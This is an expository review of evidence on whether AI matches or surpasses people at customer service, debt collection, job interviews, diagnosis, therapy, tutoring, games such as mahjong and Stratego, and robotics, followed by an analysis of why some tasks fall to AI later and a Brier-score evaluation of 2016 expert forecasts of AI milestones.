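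The evidence from telephone customer service is less favourable to AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff union that it would replace 45 jobs with a voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bank said its AI had been reducing the number of calls that reached people, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and that managers had put team leaders on the phones. The bank then apologised and reversed the cuts. It admitted that it had not considered "all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank didn't say how well the bot had performed, so the episode shows only that the bank still needed the 45 people.

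There is better evidence on debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue loan payments, partly through a randomised experiment. The AI was substantially less effective. Handing the borrowers over to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and were more likely to miss later payments. People avoiding a debt have less reason to cooperate with a machine than people who want a new bank card, which might also explain why debt was the hardest subject for Nubank's AI.

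### What does rehiring show?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, once said that its chatbot did the work of about 700 customer service employees. In 2025 it began recruiting people again. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on costs had lowered the quality of service. Klarna still uses AI for routine enquiries.

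Surveys suggest that Klarna is not alone, though they don't show how common such reversals are in customer service. *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (IBTimes UK) describes a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers, 32% of whom said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. The survey covered every kind of work and was done by Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns its money from hiring. *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* (MHL News, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staffing because of AI. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that made such cuts will rehire by 2027.

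Rehiring is weak evidence about the milestone, because a company rehires when the system it bought doesn't do the job well enough, while the milestone concerns what a leading laboratory could build within a year. Still, a system that could replace operators without annoying customers would save companies a lot of money, so the rehiring makes it less likely that one was already on the market.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI meets the telephone-banking milestone as Grace and colleagues wrote it. That would take a randomised comparison on real calls, including hard ones, and no bank seems to have published one. AI could probably match ordinary operators at replacing cards and explaining the bank's website by late 2026 if a large laboratory built a system for the purpose. It is much harder to say whether it could handle all of callers' other requests.

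### Job interviews

AI has done better in voice conversations when it asks the questions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters, who made every hiring decision. The company received 70,884 applications, and 53,660 of them were in the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

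Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, although the recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, whereas they should have been more likely to leave if recruiters had simply been too generous to them. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

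The AI seems to have done better by being consistent. It covered enough of the required topics, with a natural opening and closing, in 42% of interviews, compared with 39% for people. Recruiters gave the applicants it interviewed fewer low scores and more medium ones, but no more high ones. This is good evidence that AI surpassed the company's typical recruiter at gathering information in a structured interview. Jabarian and Henkel didn't compare it with the best recruiters, and a less structured interview for a senior job might reward different skills.

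About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine. Applicants also found the AI less natural than a human interviewer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview, which offset some of the labour saved.

### Medical consultations

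AMIE is a language-model system from Google that questions patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and didn't know whether they were typing to AMIE or to a doctor. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy and empathy.

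That comparison favored the AI because doctors rarely consult by typing to a stranger, and they could not examine the patient or see how she walked into the room. The actors playing patients also described the symptoms in their scripts, whereas a real patient may leave out an important symptom or have come about something else.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the doctor received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, researchers used each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis.

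For the 98 patients who also saw a doctor, AMIE's first suggested diagnosis was right in 56% of cases, and one of its first three was right in 75%. Its full list of up to seven included the right diagnosis in 90%. Reviewers who didn't know whether they were rating AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

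This does not show that AMIE equals a doctor, because the two did different jobs with different information. The doctors could examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't do. They could also read AMIE's diagnoses before giving their own, though 16 of the 60 who returned a survey said they hadn't had time. AMIE may therefore have improved the diagnoses it was compared against. Every patient talked to AMIE, so Brodeur and colleagues could not compare its bedside manner with a human interviewer's.

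The patients were not typical either. AMIE held 100 conversations while the clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, came about their mental health, or had no computer for the chat. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. A doctor watched every conversation by video and never had to stop one, although a doctor did have to correct AMIE once, after it described a past operation as upcoming. No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence), which would be a lot of patients in a large health system.

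### Therapy

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built to use established methods of psychotherapy. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list. After four weeks, participants with depression had improved by 6.1 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks later, the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points.

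The control group was on a waiting list and did not see a therapist, so the trial shows that Therabot is better than nothing for people like these, but not that it is as good as a therapist. People on the waiting list got better on their own, so some of the 6.1-point improvement with Therabot would probably have happened anyway. The chatbot's effect is closer to 3.5 points.

Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in other research had rated theirs with human therapists. This is surprising and worth following up, but those patients were different people with different problems. Staff also monitored the Therabot conversations and could intervene, which most users of a commercial chatbot could not count on. Human therapy can last for years and include crises, and an eight-week trial provides little evidence of how well a chatbot would handle that.

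To find out whether AI has surpassed therapists, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to one or the other and follow them for much longer than the Therabot trial did. For many people, however, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list, so the trial's comparison with a waiting list is the relevant one for them.

### Tutoring

Trials of AI tutors have given very different results, partly because researchers have compared the tutors with different things. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where instructors used active methods such as group problem-solving. Tests straight after the lessons showed that students learned more than twice as much from the AI, and they typically spent less time on the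 lesson.

An instructor in that classroom had to teach everyone at once, while the AI adapted to each student's pace. A human tutor working with one student can adapt in the same way, so the trial shows only that a good AI tutor can teach a single lesson better than a good class can.

A badly designed AI tutor can leave students worse off. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with almost 1,000 Turkish secondary school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but did 17% worse on the exam, when they no longer had the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students without AI.

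*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, 2025) compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, either a human tutor helped by text chat, or Google's LearnLM model wrote the messages and a human tutor checked them before they were sent. The tutors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. Pupils answered 66% of the first questions on the next topic correctly after help from LearnLM, compared with 61% after help from a human tutor alone.

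With so few pupils, that gap could be due to chance, and the supervising tutors deserve some of the credit. Still, the result suggests that AI can match ordinary human tutors at clearing up a specific misunderstanding by text. A tutor who sees a child every week also has to notice when the child has stopped trying and get them to start again, and none of these trials measured that.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

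People often value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that people who had described a personal situation felt more heard after reading a reply written by AI than one written by a person. But they felt less heard when they were told that a reply came from AI. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, and only the label varied. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling or care.

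This might limit what AI can achieve, though not its ability to write a comforting message, since the messages were identical. Part of the comfort in a kind letter is knowing that somebody chose to spend time on it, which a machine can't provide however well it writes. If a patient gets better partly because she believes her therapist cares about her, her preference for a person affects the result of the treatment as well as her opinion of it.

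People seem to want a human when they need sympathy, but in other work this preference is weak or even reversed, and they may prefer a machine when they fear being judged. When Jabarian and Henkel let job applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, 78% chose the AI. Those applicants had lower scores on language and reasoning tests than the ones who chose a person, so they may have expected a machine to judge them less harshly, although a human would make the decision either way. Applicants interviewed by AI were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination as those interviewed by a person (3.3% against 6.0%).

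The telephone-banking milestone, unlike the survey questions about whole occupations, has no instruction to set aside the advantage of being human, so a customer's annoyance at talking to a machine counts against the AI. A bank could measure how much of the annoyance comes from knowing this by telling only a random subset of callers that the operator is AI, but that would mean deceiving the rest.

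### Retail sales

The surveys give AI a 50% chance of surpassing retail salespeople at their whole job by the early 2030s. No published trial seems to have compared AI with shop staff across the whole job, so the best available evidence covers only parts of it.

In sales, AI is best at recommending products by text. Chatbots have steered shoppers towards sponsored books, but they weren't compared with human sellers. AI's ability to sell by telephone is less certain. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes how to build an AI caller from recordings of human sellers, but recommends that companies give AI the routine calls and leave complicated ones to people. The debt-collection experiment is another reason for caution, because sales calls also ask people for money.

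Ingka Group, Ikea's largest operator, has given its staff different work instead of replacing them. IBTimes UK reports that Ingka's chatbot can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, and that the company retrained many of its customer service workers as interior design advisers. Its design business had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2024. Ingka evidently thought it was still worth paying people to advise customers on design, although that is one company's judgment and may change.

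AI could plausibly match salespeople at selling by text within the next few years, and may have done so already. That wouldn't meet the survey's definition. A shop assistant also restocks shelves, finds the right size, takes returns and watches the door, which would require a capable robot. Nothing published so far suggests that AI is close to doing the whole job in a physical shop.

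## Why do some tasks fall to AI later than others?

The 2016 panel expected a robot to match shop staff at folding laundry within six years and AI to write a good school essay in almost ten, but AI managed the essay first. People have offered several explanations for surprises like this, but each accounts for only some tasks.

### Hidden information

AI surpassed people at poker two decades after chess, partly because poker players can't see their opponents' cards. If hidden information were the main obstacle, mahjong and Stratego should take longer still, because they hide far more than poker does.

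In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, each trying to complete a winning hand first. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada et al., 2020) estimates that a player choosing a move faces more than 10⁴⁸ possible arrangements of the hidden tiles. In heads-up hold'em the number is 1,225. Mahjong players can also interrupt the order of play, so the researchers couldn't build a regular tree of future moves and run CFR, the method poker programs use, on it.

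Their program, Suphx, started by imitating strong players. It trained on 15 million of their discards and learned to predict about 77% correctly. It then learned by playing against itself. This was slow because good moves depend on unseen tiles, so the researchers first trained a version that could see every tile and then gradually removed the extra information.

Suphx played 5,760 games on Tenhou, a mahjong site with more than 350,000 active users. Its long-run rank was 8.74 dan (the site's skill levels), against 7.46 for a group of top human players, and it placed above 99.99% of ranked players. But Tenhou doesn't admit programs to its top room, where the best players spend most of their time, so the comparison used games those players had occasionally played in the room below. These games were pooled because no individual had played enough of them. The result is good evidence that Suphx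 was better than most top players, but weak evidence that it was better than the best one. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), LuckyJ, a later program from Tencent, has beaten professionals.

Stratego was much harder for AI than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. When one piece attacks another, both are revealed and the weaker one is lost. Each player can arrange their pieces in more than 10³³ ways. That is far too many for DeepStack's method, which lists a value for each of the roughly one thousand possible hands in poker.

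DeepMind's program DeepNash did without search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play, which tends to go round in circles when information is hidden, as the bluffing did in the river example. To stop this, they adjusted the reward for each action *a*:

adjusted reward = reward − η × ln(π(*a*) ÷ π_ref(*a*))

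Here π(*a*) is how often the program takes the action, π_ref(*a*) is how often a reference strategy takes it, and η sets the size of the penalty. With η = 0.2, a program that takes an action 90% of the time when the reference takes it 50% of the time loses about 0.12 points. The program gains whatever its opponent loses to the penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. The penalty makes learning settle on a strategy, which the researchers then use as the new reference. Repeating this process leads, in theory, to a Nash equilibrium.

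In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. It ranked third on the site for both the year and all time, so it played at expert level but was not superhuman.

A group of academics did better with a program called Ataraxos (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). It also learns by self-play with a penalty, but both the penalty and the size of each learning step start large and shrink over time. A second network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where the true answers are available. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from that network, plays out its candidate moves from each one for up to 40 turns, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

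The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran calls the best Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, earned money for each win or draw, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. A program built with the same methods beat three two-time world champions at Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

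Hidden information forced researchers to find new methods, and the ones from poker didn't work in Stratego. But the amount of hidden information doesn't predict how soon AI will master a game. Mahjong hides far more than poker, yet Suphx appeared less than a year after Pluribus. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) describes the remaining challenges as games like bridge and Diplomacy, where information is incomplete and human interaction is hard to reduce to rules. That is fair for board and card games, but hidden information doesn't explain why folding a shirt is hard for a robot, since nothing important is hidden from it.

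### Cheap trials and a clear score

Programs mastered these games by playing them an enormous number of times. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go in less than 24 hours of self-play. Ataraxos played 163 million games in a week. If a program had to learn therapy from 163 million 50-minute sessions, holding them one after another would take about 15,500 years.

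Therapy also has no exact score. Patients may feel worse after a useful session, and their improvement weeks later will depend on much besides what the therapist said. Mahjong has a mild version of this problem, because a game lasts eight to 12 rounds and a leading player may sensibly lose the last round to stay ahead. Li and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the game's final result after each round, and then gave each round credit for the change in the prediction. If the prediction rises from 20 to 35 after a round, that round earns 15 points, even if Suphx lost it. They could do this because they had records of many finished games with known results, and nobody has equivalent records for therapy.

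Sokota and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which they expect to work for problems where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Recent work on Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, fits this expectation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator that runs 40 million frames a second on one graphics chip. After seven days of training on four chips, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

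This explanation doesn't hold for language models. Nobody can simulate a voter from a set of rules, yet AI is more persuasive than champion debaters in short text chats. Language models learned to argue mainly from what people had already written. AI can therefore master a task through many quick trials, a large record of people doing it, or both. Suphx used both, and after learning from human games it needed only about 2.5 million games of its own. Therapy sessions are slow and confidential, so both trials and records are scarce.

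### Learning from few examples

The survey's Go milestone limits AI to about 50,000 training games, which makes it a direct test of whether AI can learn as efficiently as people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without human games, played about 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, nearly 100 times the limit.

Alexander lists the median forecast for this milestone as about 2024 in the 2016 survey and 2032 in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues got a much later date from the 2016 survey by averaging the respondents' probability curves. No program seems to have met the milestone publicly.

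Programs are learning from fewer games. Ataraxos played about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash and became a much better player. But its 163 million games are still far more than any person could play, since someone who played 20 games a day for 40 years would reach only about 290,000.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the machines because a Go champion doesn't learn only from playing 50,000 games, but also from teachers, books and other people's games, which draw on many centuries of play. Arguably a program should be allowed to study those too, but the milestone doesn't settle whether it may.

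People also seem to learn unfamiliar video games faster than AI does. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a paper by Julian Togelius of New York University and colleagues, who wrote that a language model is almost certain to fail at a game it has never seen. Most such claims rest on older systems, and the best models have improved quickly since then, so "almost certain" is probably too strong by now.

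Inefficient learning alone can't explain why AI masters some tasks later than others. Programs surpassed people at chess, Go and poker despite needing far more practice than any person, because that practice was easy to get. Inefficient learning matters when practice is hard to get, as it usually is for robots and for work with people. The Go milestone is late because its description rules out learning from far more games than a person plays.

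### The body

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so those skills feel effortless to us even though they are very complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we are bad at it.

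Laundry is the best example of Moravec's paradox. The robotics companies Physical Intelligence and Figure have both shown robots folding clothes, but there seems to be no published test comparing a robot's speed with that of shop staff. In May 2026, Figure held a ten-hour live contest in which its robots and a person sorted parcels by finding each barcode and placing the parcel barcode-down on a conveyor belt. ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026) reports that the person won, despite stopping for breaks and lunch while the robots worked in shifts without a pause.

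Robots have done much better at other physical tasks. One of the survey's milestones was a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. The winner of Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in 2025 took about two hours and 40 minutes, which is slow for a human amateur. The organisers of the 2026 race reported a winning time of about 50 minutes, well under the human record of about 57. At that pace, five kilometres takes about 12 minutes, and no person has run it in less than 12 and a half. If the reported time is right, robots have probably reached the running milestone.

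Table tennis is in between. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* describes Ace, a Sony robot with nine cameras to locate the ball and three more systems to measure its spin. In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who typically train 20 hours a week, and lost both of its matches against professionals.

Running, table tennis and laundry all require a body, so that requirement can't explain why robots' results on them differ so much. The difference more likely comes from how well engineers can simulate each task. They can simulate running well because the robot repeats a similar movement on a fairly predictable surface, but a crumpled shirt is harder to simulate because it can take countless shapes and bends whenever the robot touches it. The ease of running many trials may therefore explain part of Moravec's paradox too. The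 paradox also doesn't explain why AI hasn't surpassed therapists who work by text.

### Social intelligence

Frey and Osborne (2013) named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on measures of what each job requires. The measures for social intelligence were perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others.

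Forecasters didn't expect all work with people to fall to AI late. Frey and Osborne gave recreational therapists less than a 1% chance of automation, but retail salespeople 92% and telemarketers 99%. They argued that jobs demanding a lot of social skill are hard to automate, and they thought that selling over the phone demanded little. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were much more cautious in their forecasts for retail.

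Persuasion has turned out to be a poor example of a bottleneck, at least in text. After ChatGPT came out, Frey and Osborne revisited their argument in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that AI could now handle many on-screen interactions, but argued that face-to-face interactions would remain hard to automate.

Limiting the claim to in-person social tasks fits the evidence better, but it changes the explanation. If AI can do a social task by text but not in person, part of the remaining difficulty is that it lacks a body, and part is that people care who they are dealing with. The narrower claim also doesn't fit debt collection, where AI callers did worse than people although nobody met face to face. A borrower can ignore a machine without embarrassment, and it's hard to see how better social skills would fix that. AI also still has trouble with partners who expect human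 conventions, but mainly when it has learned by playing only with itself.

### Has anyone really tried?

AI has taken longer than forecasters expected to beat the best players at Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to knock down structures and destroy the pigs inside. The game should have been easy for AI because it needs no conversation and no body, and it gives an exact score. Both the 2016 and 2022 panels expected this to happen before any other milestone on the list. Alexander notes that, of the milestones the 2016 respondents had given a 90% chance of being reached by early 2023, it was the only one that had still not been reached.

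Lack of effort, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason some tasks fall to AI later than others. Academic teams have competed since 2012 to build a program that plays Angry Birds as well as the best people, the goal that the organiser, Jochen Renz, gives in *AIBIRDS*. The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine* reports that the 16 entrants in the 2012 Sydney contest had five weeks to write a program. Renz told the paper that chess is clearly defined, but "in Angry Birds you have no idea what will happen".

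AI progress at Angry Birds was slow. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018) reports that 44 of the 45 people who played against the four best programs beat all of them. A year later, the neural network in *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (2019) solved three of eight new levels and scored less than half as many points as the leading program, which didn't use a neural network. The 2019 winning team wrote in the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* (2019) that beating human champions would still take some time.

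General-purpose models did no better. In *DeepPHY* (2025), the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 41% of the Angry Birds levels, while a non-expert cleared 65%. The models sometimes hit an exposed pig, but they rarely found the one block whose removal would bring down a whole tower. That model is now old, and newer ones may do much better. Still, as of October 2026, there seems to be no public report of any program beating the best human players.

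No leading laboratory appears to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. Three researchers with four graphics chips trained an AI to master Generals.io, an obscure game, in a week once they had a fast simulator. A large laboratory could probably do the same for Angry Birds, in which case the milestone has been feasible for years by the survey's definition. But nobody can prove this without doing it, and new Angry Birds levels may be harder for an AI to handle than new Generals.io opponents.

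"Nobody tried" can also be used to excuse any forecast that was too early, and trying isn't always enough. DeepMind's work on Stratego involved dozens of researchers over several years and still fell short of the best players because it lacked a good enough method. According to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), training DeepNash, DeepMind's system, would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices, while Ataraxos cost less than $8,000.

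### Law, trust and cost

Some tasks can stay with people even after AI is able to do them. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, however well the AI performs. Customers may prefer a person even when a machine does the job equally well. A system may also cost more than the worker it would replace.

Rules that restrict the use of AI can also slow its learning. Privacy law limits how many therapy sessions a developer can collect, and a company that expects regulators to block a product has less reason to build it. Rules can also make an AI's ability harder to measure, as when Tenhou's rule kept Suphx from playing the opponents who could have shown whether it was the best in the world.

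### Do these features reproduce the order?

The table scores eight tasks on six possible obstacles, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. It leaves out law, trust and cost because they mostly delay the use of AI. "Few records" means few examples of people doing the task are recorded in a form that a program can learn from. "Little effort" means no leading laboratory seems to have made a serious attempt.

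| Task | Hidden information | No cheap trials or clear score | Few records | Body | Social skill | Little effort | Total | AI beat top people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1997 |
| Go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2016 |
| Heads-up hold'em | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2017 |
| Stratego | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2025 |
| Angry Birds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not shown |
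| Persuasion by text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2026, against debaters |
| Folding laundry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | not shown |
| Therapy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | not shown |

The order in which tasks fell to AI fits their obstacle totals surprisingly well. Of the 28 pairs of tasks, 20 have different totals and a known order, and in 19 of those the task with fewer obstacles fell first. In the other pair, Angry Birds, with one obstacle, has held out longer than persuasion, with three.

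That success is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone choosing the features already knows the answers. For example, without the column for effort, Angry Birds would have no obstacles and should have fallen around the same time as chess and Go, so the column is there mainly to explain that exception. The scores are also debatable. Someone could argue that persuasion trials are easy to run, since researchers have run tens of thousands of short conversations, or that therapists have published plenty of transcripts.

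A much cruder rule, that games fall to AI before everything else, does almost as well. It gets 12 of 13 pairs right and, like the earlier rule, fails on Angry Birds versus persuasion. With eight tasks and this much freedom in choosing features, many different explanations would fit.

The table also can't explain gaps between tasks with the same total. Chess and Go have identical scores, but AI surpassed people at Go 19 years after chess, mostly because Go has far more possible positions and it's much harder to judge who is ahead. Telephone banking would get the same three points as persuasion, for hidden information, no simulator and social skill, yet AI hasn't been shown to match operators across the whole job.

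A fairer test of counting obstacles would be to use the totals to make predictions about tasks that people still do better than AI. The totals imply that robots will match shop staff at folding laundry before AI surpasses therapists. That could easily be wrong, since a chatbot needs no new hardware and language models have already learned a great deal about conversation from text. The method will have failed this test if a good trial shows AI beating therapists while shop staff are still faster at folding.

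## How accurate have the forecasts been, and what do they say now?

In 2016, the typical respondent who answered in years gave a 90% chance that robots would fold laundry as well as shop staff by 2026, and nobody has publicly shown a robot that can. One missed forecast is weak evidence of a panel's accuracy, so judging a panel requires a score that covers many forecasts.

### The Brier score

The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gave AI a 90% chance at poker and a 30% chance at laundry, and AI managed only poker:

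poker: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

laundry: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Her score is the average of the two, 0.05. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot, since giving 90% to something that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

In February 2023, an analyst scored the 2016 forecasts for all 32 milestones, using the median answers of respondents who had given the years by which each milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if a laboratory could build the system within a year, so the analyst compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had publicly achieved after six and a half.

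Those forecasts implied that about nine milestones would be feasible, and the analyst judged that AI had reached ten. For each milestone, the panel's forecast had three probabilities, each with its own date. The score used the highest probability whose date had passed, or 10% if none of the dates had passed.

| Panel's probability | Milestones | Reached | Cost of each one reached | Cost of each one not reached |
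|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The penalties add up to 6.8, and dividing by 32 gives a score of 0.21. The panel's best forecast was for poker, the only milestone it put at 90%. Most of the total came from six milestones that AI reached after the panel had given them only a 10% chance, including explaining moves in games and transcribing speech.

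The rounding didn't hurt the panel's score, although it looks harsh in cases like telephone banking, which counts as 10% even though its 50% date was only six months past the cutoff. If we instead join each milestone's three points with straight lines and read off the probability at the cutoff, the score is 0.22.

The analyst also scored some imaginary panels. The last row of the table adds a comparison with someone who knew in advance that AI would reach ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ones.

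| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The 2016 panel | 0.21 |
| Same panel, every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Same panel, every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Same panel, every milestone 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| Same panel, every milestone 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Same dates, shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |
| 10%, 50% or 90%, picked at random each time | 0.36 |
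| 31% for every milestone | 0.21 |

The analyst concluded that the panel had been roughly right about the speed of progress and, to a lesser degree, about which areas would move fastest. The evidence on speed is decent, since shifting every date earlier or later worsens the score. The evidence on order is weaker than it looks, because the 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have matched the panel's score, although nobody in 2016 knew how many milestones would be met.

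### Disputed grades

The score also depends on who decides what AI has achieved. The analyst first published a score of 0.19, then changed two grades after readers objected. StarCraft went from reached to not reached, and explaining moves in games went from not reached to reached. The second change raised the score to 0.21. The StarCraft change had no effect because the panel had given StarCraft a 50% chance, which scores 0.25 whether or not AI has reached the milestone.

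AlphaStar, the DeepMind program behind the StarCraft dispute, ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019 but did not reliably beat the champions. The milestone also requires a program to play "given a video of the screen", which AlphaStar did not do. People who count the milestone as feasible reply that DeepMind had limited how fast the program could act, because beating people through speed is dull. They argue that an unrestricted version might well have beaten anyone, and that a laboratory could have trained a second network to read the screen.

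That argument is fairly convincing, since the StarCraft milestone sets no limit on speed. Someone who cares about strategy could still object that a program that wins by clicking faster hasn't outplayed its opponent. No program seems to have publicly met the milestone as written since then, so it is probably feasible but hasn't been demonstrated.

The evidence for the grade on explaining moves is thin. ChatGPT had explained its own moves in Scrabble, and it gave a clear account of another program's play when the analyst asked it to *imagine* watching that program. That second account could satisfy a layman, but the game was imaginary, so the account explained no real moves.

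The history essay divided graders too. A teacher had marked two ChatGPT essays at 9 out of 20 or lower, so the analyst counted the milestone as not reached. Alexander counted it as reached in 2023, and this is the only milestone on which his grades for the 2016 survey differ from the analyst's final ones. Accepting his grade would raise the panel's Brier score to 0.24, because the panel's forecast counted as only 10%. (Alexander's own grades also vary. He treats speech transcription as reached when he reviews the 2016 survey and as not reached when he reviews the 2022 one.)

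Other disputes were about how to interpret a single word. One milestone asks for a system that can write simple sorting code when "given only" a description and some examples. Language models had seen plenty of sorting code in training, so under a strict reading they don't qualify. The analyst replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it is asked to do the task, just as a StarCraft program "given" video could have trained on other things. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice changes the Brier score by 0.025, nearly as much as making all the panel's dates 1.2 times sooner.

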